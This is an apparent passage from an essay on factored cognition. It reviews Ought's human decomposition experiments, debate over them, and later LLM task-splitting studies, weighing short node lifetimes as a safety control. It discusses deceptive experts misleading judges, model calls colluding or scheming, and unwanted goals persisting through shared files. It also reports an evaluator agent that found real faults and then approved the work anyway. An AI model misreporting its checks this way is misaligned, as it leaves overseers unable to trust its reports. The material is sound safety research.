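The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought estimated that a question that takes one person five to ten minutes takes at least one to two hours this way, about twelve times as long. Each session lasted only an hour. Ought concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It was confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but it suspected that the sessions had not reached the hardest part of the problem.

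Ought found that the 90-second limit forced people to divide up the work but also made them frantic, which may have made the task harder than necessary. It became more optimistic about limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace, and its later tree experiments did this. Ought's reasons for choosing short lifetimes, and later for moving away from them, were largely practical.

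To save time, Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with unlimited time and full background information. Oracles answered the sub-questions that ordinary participants could clearly have split up, and the short-lived nodes handled those where this was less certain. A success with oracles would therefore depend partly on the assumption that ordinary participants could have done the oracles' work.

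### Programming in ten-minute turns

The other half of the hours went into Relay, in which about 100 programmers signed up to solve puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both mathematics and code. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. There are six ways for the number 5, which are easy to list by hand, but more than 190 million for 100, so somebody has to find a shortcut and program it.

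Each player had ten minutes with a shared document for notes and a shared code editor, then left. The next player could see everything earlier players had kept. A relay ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the website could check automatically.

Ought counted 281 turns on 40 puzzles, which took about 47 hours of work and produced four solutions. The organisers thought one of their players would need 20 to 90 minutes to solve such a puzzle alone. The average puzzle received seven turns, or 70 minutes, so many relays stopped when one person working alone might not have finished either. Some players also lacked the skill to solve these puzzles under any conditions. The organisers concluded that a relay of inexperienced players was probably less efficient than one person, but they made no rigorous comparison.

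Individual puzzles show more about where the handovers worked.

| Puzzle | Length of relay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Prize Strings | 3 turns | Solved, with each player building on the last |
| Empty Chairs | 7 players | Unsolved, after steady progress on the mathematics |
| A Scoop of Blancmange | 13 attempts | Final answer wrong by 0.00000001 |
| Pandigital Step Numbers | 41 players | Unsolved, with a one-line error still in the code |

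The 41 players had ten minutes each, almost seven hours in total. The program was supposed to track which digits a number contained, but one line wrongly marked the first digit as absent. To find that line, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a long program written by other people, which was hard to do in ten minutes. Someone working alone could easily have made the same mistake, but would have known which parts of the program they had already tested.

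The sub-tasks that players could finish in one turn were those that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. In one relay, the players needed a fast way to check whether a number was prime, which one of them could write in ten minutes. In other cases, a player opened a ten-page document with no clear next step and spent the entire turn reading.

Players developed better habits. They restated the puzzle in simpler terms, wrote tests for finished parts, and kept lists of tasks that were ready to do. In at least one relay, they proposed reserving some turns for tidying the notes. But players usually needed several attempts to learn to leave the next player in a good position instead of making as much progress as possible themselves. Since the pool was large and few players returned often, many never got that practice.

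### Judging experts in pieces

In March 2019, Ought switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to judge experts' answers in pieces. Its *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. If an expert can already answer a question well, a tree doesn't need to work it out again. Checking is often easier than doing, as with a completed sudoku. Producing anything interesting from small pieces had turned out to need extremely large trees. Judgements are also more useful for training, because a verdict that one answer is better than another can serve as a reward, while a record of good work doesn't show how bad a different attempt is.

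This change moved the hardest thinking from the short-lived nodes to the experts, who had more time. Limiting the judges, however strictly, does nothing to stop an expert from forming long-term goals.

In a typical experiment, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read only 650 characters, or around 110 words, and the review was much longer. Two experts who could read the whole review proposed different answers, one honestly and one to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions before choosing. Each question produced two competing replies, and a new judge had to choose between them, and so on until a judge chose without asking anything. Neither expert could misquote the review or lie about where a quotation appeared in it, but the malicious one could make false claims about what the review meant. More than 60 people took part, together working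 over 150 hours a week.

Ought said it had not yet shown that the method worked reliably. Participants found tactics for these reviews but few that seemed likely to work elsewhere. One careless judge could let the malicious expert win, so Ought planned to have several people answer each sub-question and vote.

The trees also remained too large. One ran for more than two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 pieces of work by 22 people, and still did not reach an answer. If every judge asks all six questions, a tree with four levels needs 259 judges. Ought reduced this to four by having the two experts agree on a single path to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else. But the judges never see the other branches, so they depend on the honest expert to recognise where the deception lies.

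### One step of an argument about a film

Ought (2020) describes a simpler test. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from quotations, either directly or through subclaims, and a second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, with up to about 600 characters of evidence, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The judges saw neither the review nor the other steps. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

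Ought collected 2,722 judgements on 49 arguments, with at least four judges for each step. The table shows the results with the settings that accepted the most true claims while rarely accepting false ones. The totals vary slightly because two arguments had too few judgements in their longer form.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
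| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Argument split into subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. The evidence therefore helped, but Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, and two other settings reduced accuracy on the longer arguments to 59% and 55%. A tree is useful only if extra levels help, but splitting the argument into subclaims made almost no difference compared with showing quotations alone.

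The rule that every step must pass also becomes stricter as trees grow. If judges accept each sound step 80% of the time, independently, a sound argument with four steps passes 41% of the time and one with twenty steps passes about 1% of the time. Ought expected larger trees to do better because each step would be simpler, but for that to work, judges would have to accept sound steps much more reliably.

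Many errors came from evidence that made sense only as a whole. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations supporting it, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats". The signs that they were older were scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. In other cases, a critic's admiration came through over a paragraph or more of scene description, but not in any single sentence. These reviews were each a single page, so the problem arises even in texts much shorter than a book.

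Ought listed further weaknesses. Its employees, who knew the purpose of the study, wrote both the claims and the arguments, and they chose claims that suited short arguments. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step. Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones but was brittle.

Wei Dai wrote in a comment on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the results did not seem very conclusive, and asked what had happened to the planned follow-up. Ought had finished this line of experiments at the end of 2019 and moved on to building software for forecasters.

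### Whether the failures count against decomposition

In 2022, in a deliberately one-sided account of his intuitions, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that anyone who had worked in a company could have predicted why Relay failed. In his view, HCH is an infinite bureaucracy, and bureaucracies perform badly even though most bureaucrats are decent people who want to help, because it is hard to coordinate people and to divide work into parts that fit together.

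Wentworth's main evidence is that firms would profit greatly from dividing intellectual work well and still struggle to do it. For example, a business owner who knows the law will usually draft a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, because one person then understands both the law and what the business needs. A commenter with experience in engineering teams added that ten people designing a device have to explain things to one another constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a different algorithm. He thought that a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would ruin the project.

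A participant had also told Wentworth that the notes in Relay were mostly useless, and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the puzzle in a single turn. Prize Strings is a counterexample, since three players quickly built on each other's work. With only four solutions in total, neither story is strong evidence.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that he had predicted such results before anyone played. He had guessed that a relay would need more than 250 person-hours, or 1,500 players, to solve one hard puzzle, over five times the total for all 40 puzzles in Relay. He thought puzzles that take one person 45 minutes were much more feasible, and he would have been much more optimistic if each player had been given 30 minutes.

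Other defenders of Ought's project made a similar point about scale. They had never expected a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without further help, and Ought had talked from early on about larger trees, automated decomposition and reusing saved work. If both sides expected failure, the failure is weak evidence. For example, if a supporter gave the experiment a 90% chance of failing and a critic gave it 99%, the failure shifts the odds in the critic's favour by a factor of only 1.1.

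Shah also thought that a tree of identical models would have advantages over a company. Designers could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas a company has to teach each employee separately. After 100 rounds of amplification, the tree would also be far larger than any company and might use strategies that no human organisation could. Wentworth accepted the argument about shared procedures but said researchers should then give high priority to testing them on people. He rejected the argument from size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and one could defend any failed scheme by supposing that this trend reverses at some enormous scale.

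Wei Dai questioned how fair a comparison companies are, since economists attribute much of their inefficiency to conflicts of interest, which copies of one person might not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked in start-ups of about 20 people who mostly shared aims, and they still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

The reply about scale is a persuasive defence against Relay's results, but it leaves factored cognition with little support from experiments on people. Ought's work gives good reason to expect large overheads when strangers with little practice have only minutes each, but it can't show whether a trained team, or a tree thousands of times larger, would overcome those overheads.

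### What extra hours are worth

Ought did not measure how much better people would have done with longer turns. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks that METR released in 2024, gives a rough idea for longer periods. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*, part of a Stanford University institute's work on tracking AI, reports that the top AI systems scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the people scored twice as high as the AI systems. If H is the human score, A is the AI score and the subscripts are hours,

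H₃₂/H₂ = 2A₃₂ ÷ (A₂/4) = 8 × A₃₂/A₂

As long as the AI systems did no worse with more time, the human score rose at least eightfold when the time rose sixteenfold.

METR's 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so part of the gain came from having several tries. But METR also found people slightly ahead of the AI systems at eight hours, which by the same reasoning implies that people's scores rose at least fourfold between two hours and eight.

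AI systems have improved greatly since 2024, but the human results are still informative. Experts seem to achieve little in the first two hours of such tasks, probably because they spend much of that time understanding the problem. Ten minutes is a twelfth of that time. A relay would need one expert's notes to spare the next expert the same preparation, and RE-Bench did not test whether they could.

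### Whether anyone looked for goals or manipulation

All of these experiments measured capability. Ought did not report asking participants whether they had formed lasting aims, comparing the motives of people who had ten minutes and people who had a day, or tracing whether an aim passed from one player to the next. The results therefore provide no direct evidence that short lifetimes keep long-term goals from forming.

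The 2019 experiments came closest to testing manipulation, because one expert in each was trying to deceive the judge. But the rules assigned that goal, and the expert had far more time and information than the judge. The set-up resembles an attack by an outsider more than manipulation of one short-lived node by another. Ought did not report how often the malicious experts won.

In the film study, the judges' average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. The quotations were all genuine, so the expert misled the judges by choosing what they saw, as Armstrong's valet did with the photo albums. A hundred words were enough for this, at least with judges who couldn't check the rest of the review.

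Relay could have tested manipulation between nodes with little extra work. The organisers could have asked one player to secretly steer the group towards a bad method, then counted how many later players noticed. The 41-player relay gives some reason to expect that few would have. Its players wanted a correct answer and could read all the code, but they still didn't fix a one-line error that nobody was trying to hide.

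## Experiments with language models that work in short contexts

A relay of language models can be far longer than a relay of people because each turn costs so little. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) ran a relay that completed more than a million steps without a mistake, with each step given to the model as a separate task.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575 moves.

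Each call to the model (GPT-4.1 mini) received the rules, a strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed both to the next call. Each answer could use at most 750 tokens. In earlier tests by other researchers, models that had to write out the whole solution in one run did well with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) but almost always failed with more.

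### Voting on every step

Suppose each call has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting its step wrong, which is about the right order of magnitude for this experiment. The chance of getting every step right is then 0.999^1,048,575, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

Meyerson and colleagues therefore asked for each step several times, until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer (the worst case), the vote is right with probability

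1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

| Lead required (k) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance that every step is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 1,000 | Less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The researchers used a lead of three, which at this error rate takes about 3.15 million calls. Even a model that was wrong one time in ten would need a lead of only eight, which takes about ten calls per step, for a 95% chance of a perfect run. The method applies the principle of reliability amplification to very small pieces of work.

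The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected by chance, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. Answers that were very long or badly formatted were more likely to be wrong, so the researchers discarded them and asked again, which reduced the number of shared errors.

The experiment doesn't show that a call should do only one step. If p is the probability of getting a step right, the researchers' formula implies that giving each call m steps multiplies the cost per step of a usable vote by 1/p^(m−1), because longer sequences are less likely to match. With one error in 1,000 steps, calls of 100 steps would cost about 10% more per step than one-step calls, and calls of 10,000 steps would cost about 22,000 times as much. The formula assumes that a model is equally reliable throughout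 a long answer, but accuracy fell to around 90% once answers passed 700 tokens.

### Why the puzzle suits the method

This task is unusually easy to hand over from one call to the next, because the position of the disks contains nearly everything the next call needs, however many moves came before. Each of the 20 disks is on one of three pegs, and its size fixes its place in the stack, so there are 3²⁰ possible positions, about 3.5 billion. Any of them can be recorded in 32 bits, while a 500-word note takes up roughly 24,000.

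Each step also has one correct answer, so the software can count votes by checking whether answers match exactly. Two good plans for a pension fund would rarely match word for word. The error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so the steps are all about equally hard.

Most importantly, the researchers supplied the strategy. They distinguish *insight* (coming up with a plan) from *execution* (carrying it out), and they tested only execution. A model allowed to write and run code could solve the puzzle with a short program. They also tried a more general version, in which some calls proposed ways to split a problem and others voted on the proposals. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, and leave open whether there are important problems that can't be split this way.

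Meyerson and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that splitting tasks into very small steps would make AI safer, because developers could restrict what each call sees, audit each call easily and make it harder for calls to collude. A call that sees 20 disks has little opportunity to scheme, but it also has no information about what the moves are for, so it would carry out a harmful strategy as faithfully as a harmless one.

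### When splitting pays

*Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) had a model split problems itself. Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024, received a problem and either classified it as small enough to solve or split it into sub-problems, up to a fixed number. Each sub-problem went to a new call, which could split it again, and further calls merged the answers.

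The call for each sub-problem received neither the original question nor the history above it, so the sub-problem had to include everything needed to solve it. Answers passed upwards, as in weak HCH, but the software could also insert one sub-problem's answer into another sub-problem. The only limit on a call's length was the model's choice of when to stop splitting.

The researchers compared splitting problems with single runs that reasoned step by step. They gave the single-run method several attempts at each problem and took a vote, so that both methods used similar amounts of computation. They tested 100 problems at each level of difficulty. The single runs did as well or better on short problems, but splitting did better on longer ones.

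| Task | Type of examples in the prompt | Length at which splitting began to win |
|---|---|---|
| Join one letter from each word in a list | Same task | Between 20 and 50 words |
| Join one letter from each word in a list | Other tasks | Between 10 and 20 words |
| Replace words with their lengths, then reverse the list | Other tasks | Between 5 and 7 words |

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also proved two conditions that splitting must meet to improve accuracy. Let d be the chance of splitting a problem correctly, m the chance of merging the answers correctly, and u the chance of solving the problem directly. The first condition is

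d × m > u

The second is that every sub-problem must be easier than the original. If a model splits problems correctly 95% of the time and merges answers correctly 95% of the time, both steps succeed about 90% of the time (d × m). A model that already solves 92% of the problems directly would solve fewer by splitting them, even if it answered every sub-problem perfectly.

The proof assumes that the merging call can't repair mistakes. In the experiments it sometimes did, usually by ignoring a faulty sub-answer and solving the larger problem itself. This works only when the larger problem is small enough for one call, so it would help least near the top of a large tree.

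These are toy tasks that a few lines of code could do, and the researchers note that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, are harder to divide. The conditions are more useful than the exact lengths. They imply that splitting can become less worthwhile as models improve, unless the models also get better at splitting and merging.

### Reading through a program

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let a model decide, by writing code, which node in the tree reads which part of a long document. The software stores the document as a variable in a running Python session. The top-level model initially sees only the document's length, a short extract from the beginning and instructions for reading the rest. It then writes code to search the text, split it, send pieces to other model calls and store their answers in further variables.

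A loop of a few lines can therefore start thousands of calls, each isolated in a fresh context. The calls need not be short, because their only limit is the model's context window. For GPT-5, that is 272,000 tokens, or 136 times the 2,000-token cap based on ten minutes of speech.

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of using GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the sub-calls. In the OOLONG test, the model has to classify nearly every line of a text and add up the results. A harder version, OOLONG-Pairs, involves nearly every pair of lines. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model has to combine facts from a few of 1,000 documents. The table gives each method's score out of 100 and average cost per question.

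| Method | OOLONG (131,000 tokens) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000 tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct call | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0 (too long) |
| Summarising as the context fills | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 70.5 ($0.57) |
| Text in a variable, no sub-calls | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) | 88.0 ($0.44) |
| Text in a variable, with sub-calls | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) | 91.3 ($0.99) |

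The third row shows how much the variable helps without sub-calls. On BrowseComp-Plus, it accounts for nearly all of the improvement, because code can find the few relevant documents. Sub-calls matter more when a model has to understand every line, since a keyword search can't classify the lines. The much smaller GPT-5 nano wrote the summaries, so the summarising method might have done better with a stronger model.

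These results compare methods with different costs. On OOLONG, the method with sub-calls cost about three times as much as a direct call, and nobody tested how well a vote among three direct calls would have done. On OOLONG-Pairs, it cost twice as much, but the direct call failed almost completely. The typical run with sub-calls was cheaper than a direct call, but a few runs where an answer was hard to find raised the average.

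Yang, Srebro and Li proved that deep recursion has far more computing power than shallow recursion, but a model has to be reliable enough to use it. Letting sub-calls make their own sub-calls raised GPT-5's score on OOLONG-Pairs from 58.0 to 76.0 at three levels, though the test had only 20 questions. With the open model Qwen3-Coder, adding a second level lowered the OOLONG score from 48.0 to 26.0. This model often made syntax errors, and each extra level required more code in which it could make them.

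Zhang and colleagues also tried problems that are hard because of the reasoning they need, not the length of the text. The recursive method raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% in one run to 50.6%, but lowered its score on mathematics from 26.0% to 5.6% and on computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, these two scores rose to 32.0% and 46.0%. So in these subjects the model could solve the pieces but often couldn't find a good way to divide the problems. The large gains in logic and chess may come partly from being able to run code.

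Models can learn some of this skill through training. Qwen3-8B, a small model, improved by a median of 28% across the four main tests after training on 1,000 examples of the method from unrelated tasks.

### The same budget, split and unsplit

Most of these tests favour splitting because they consist of many similar pieces. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It compares single agents with small teams on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for 260 combinations in all.

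The teams and the single agents had the same tools and the same maximum number of rounds in total, so each team member ran for fewer rounds than an agent working alone. In some teams a coordinator assigned tasks and combined the results, much as a parent node does. In others the agents talked to one another, with or without a coordinator, or worked separately while the software simply joined their answers.

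| Benchmark | Single agent's success rate | Best type of team | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so the best teams in finance succeeded 63.1% of the time. The average effect of splitting across all benchmarks and team types was −0.3%, because large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

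In the financial tasks, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. None needed the others' results until the end. In the Minecraft tasks, each action changed what the next one should be. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, because looking up a recipe is instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

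Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The condition d × m > u predicts this but doesn't fully explain the results, since a single agent succeeded on only about a third of the command-line tasks and most types of team still did no better. Their statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations held back for testing, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in performance.

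The researchers estimate that teams of agents also needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to perform equally well. One measure of error, based on the extra work that mistakes caused, rose 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and 4.4-fold when they had a coordinator. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

Some of the differences are too small to rely on. The software and command-line benchmarks covered only 20 tasks per combination, and the best teams' loss in software was about two tasks out of 160. The results for finance and Minecraft are more reliable. They suggest that short node lifetimes reduce performance only a little when a node's work stands alone, but a great deal when each step depends on the last.

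### A compiler in 2,000 sessions

Large software projects contain both kinds of work. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor.

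Each session started in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier ones. Sessions averaged about 70,000 output tokens and about a million input tokens. At 100 tokens per second, writing the output would take roughly 12 minutes, which is close to the lifetime of a ten-minute node, but tests and other tools added to the running time.

The sessions worked from a shared store of files that held the code and its history, progress notes, and lists of failed approaches. An agent claimed a task by creating a small file with the task's name, so that others would choose something else. There was no coordinator, and each agent usually took the next obvious problem.

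This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass. It stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel, because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, divided the problem by compiling most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault lay in the files built with the new compiler, so different agents could look for different bugs. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those pairs required another method.

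A person therefore did the hardest part of the decomposition, as the researchers had for the Towers of Hanoi. Carlini says most of his effort went into the tests and other feedback that agents used to work out how to make progress. He didn't spend the same $20,000 on a single long run, so the project shows that bounded sessions can produce a large program, but not how much the session limits hurt the result.

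The compiler produced less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations switched off. Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke old ones. The agents never produced start-up code small enough for one type of processor, so the compiler used GCC for that part. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison quotes a review by Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, that calls the compiler "a competent textbook implementation". Compilers are well understood and have extensive test suites, which probably helped agents that had to relearn the project in every session.

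More agents would not necessarily have reduced token use. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, across several app-building tasks, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total use kept rising beyond that size.

### How much passes between calls

The 32-bit note in the Towers of Hanoi is enough for a million moves because the earlier moves no longer matter. But a new session working on a compiler has to fit its work to decisions that earlier sessions made. At 40 characters a line, the finished code alone came to about 32 million bits, a million times the size of the Hanoi note. Sessions could also leave notes of any length.

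Zhang and colleagues' method falls between the two. A sub-call has access only to the text it receives, but its answer can stay in the Python session for as long as the top-level model is working. The top-level model might have room for only 136 turns if each adds 2,000 tokens to its context, but it can still work through millions of tokens because the document and the partial results are stored outside that context.

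In each of these systems, the calls can be brief because something else persists, including the goal. Every session on the compiler began with the same prompt, which described the project and told the agent to keep going until the result was perfect. The agents therefore pursued one aim for two weeks, even though they remembered nothing from earlier sessions. A person wrote this aim and it was harmless, but an unwanted goal could also survive in the files that make such projects possible.

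The Towers of Hanoi relay had much less room for this, since voting would remove anything a call recorded other than the right position. Voting can only protect against this when there is one right answer to compare with, and the notes that a large project needs rarely have one.

### Resets that newer models did not need

Models often work worse as their context fills, which has given developers a practical reason to keep sessions short. In March 2026, Anthropic described a system it had built in 2025 for long programming jobs. One agent turned the specification into a list of tasks, and a series of other agents built one feature at a time, each leaving files for the next. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to finish too early when it seemed to be approaching its context limit. Summarising the earlier work within the same session wasn't enough to prevent this, so the developers cleared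 the context and started a fresh agent from a written handover.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped finishing early, and Anthropic dropped the resets. In a new system, agents worked in one continuous session, with automatic summaries when the context grew too long. The work was still divided into stages, each building one feature, but the developers removed the stages too with Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the resets as an example of how assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date.

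Other divisions of labour remained useful. Anthropic kept a planner because the model attempted less ambitious applications without one. It also kept a separate evaluator to test the results, but had to correct the evaluator's instructions several times. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults, then judged them unimportant and approved the work. A parent node that checks its children's answers could fail in the same way.

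Anthropic compared an early version of the system, using Opus 4.5, with a single agent. Both had to build a program for making simple video games. The single agent's games didn't respond to the controls, while the full system produced one that could be played. But the full system cost more than 20 times as much and no longer used context resets, so the comparison provides little evidence about short sessions.

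The change from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6 matters more for node lifetime. When a model loses track during long jobs, frequent restarts can improve its work, and a developer may adopt them without caring about safety. Once a model can manage a long job by itself, each restart adds the work of writing and reading a handover, and loses whatever the handover leaves out. Developers who kept the limit on node lifetime would then be accepting the extra work and lost information mainly for safety.
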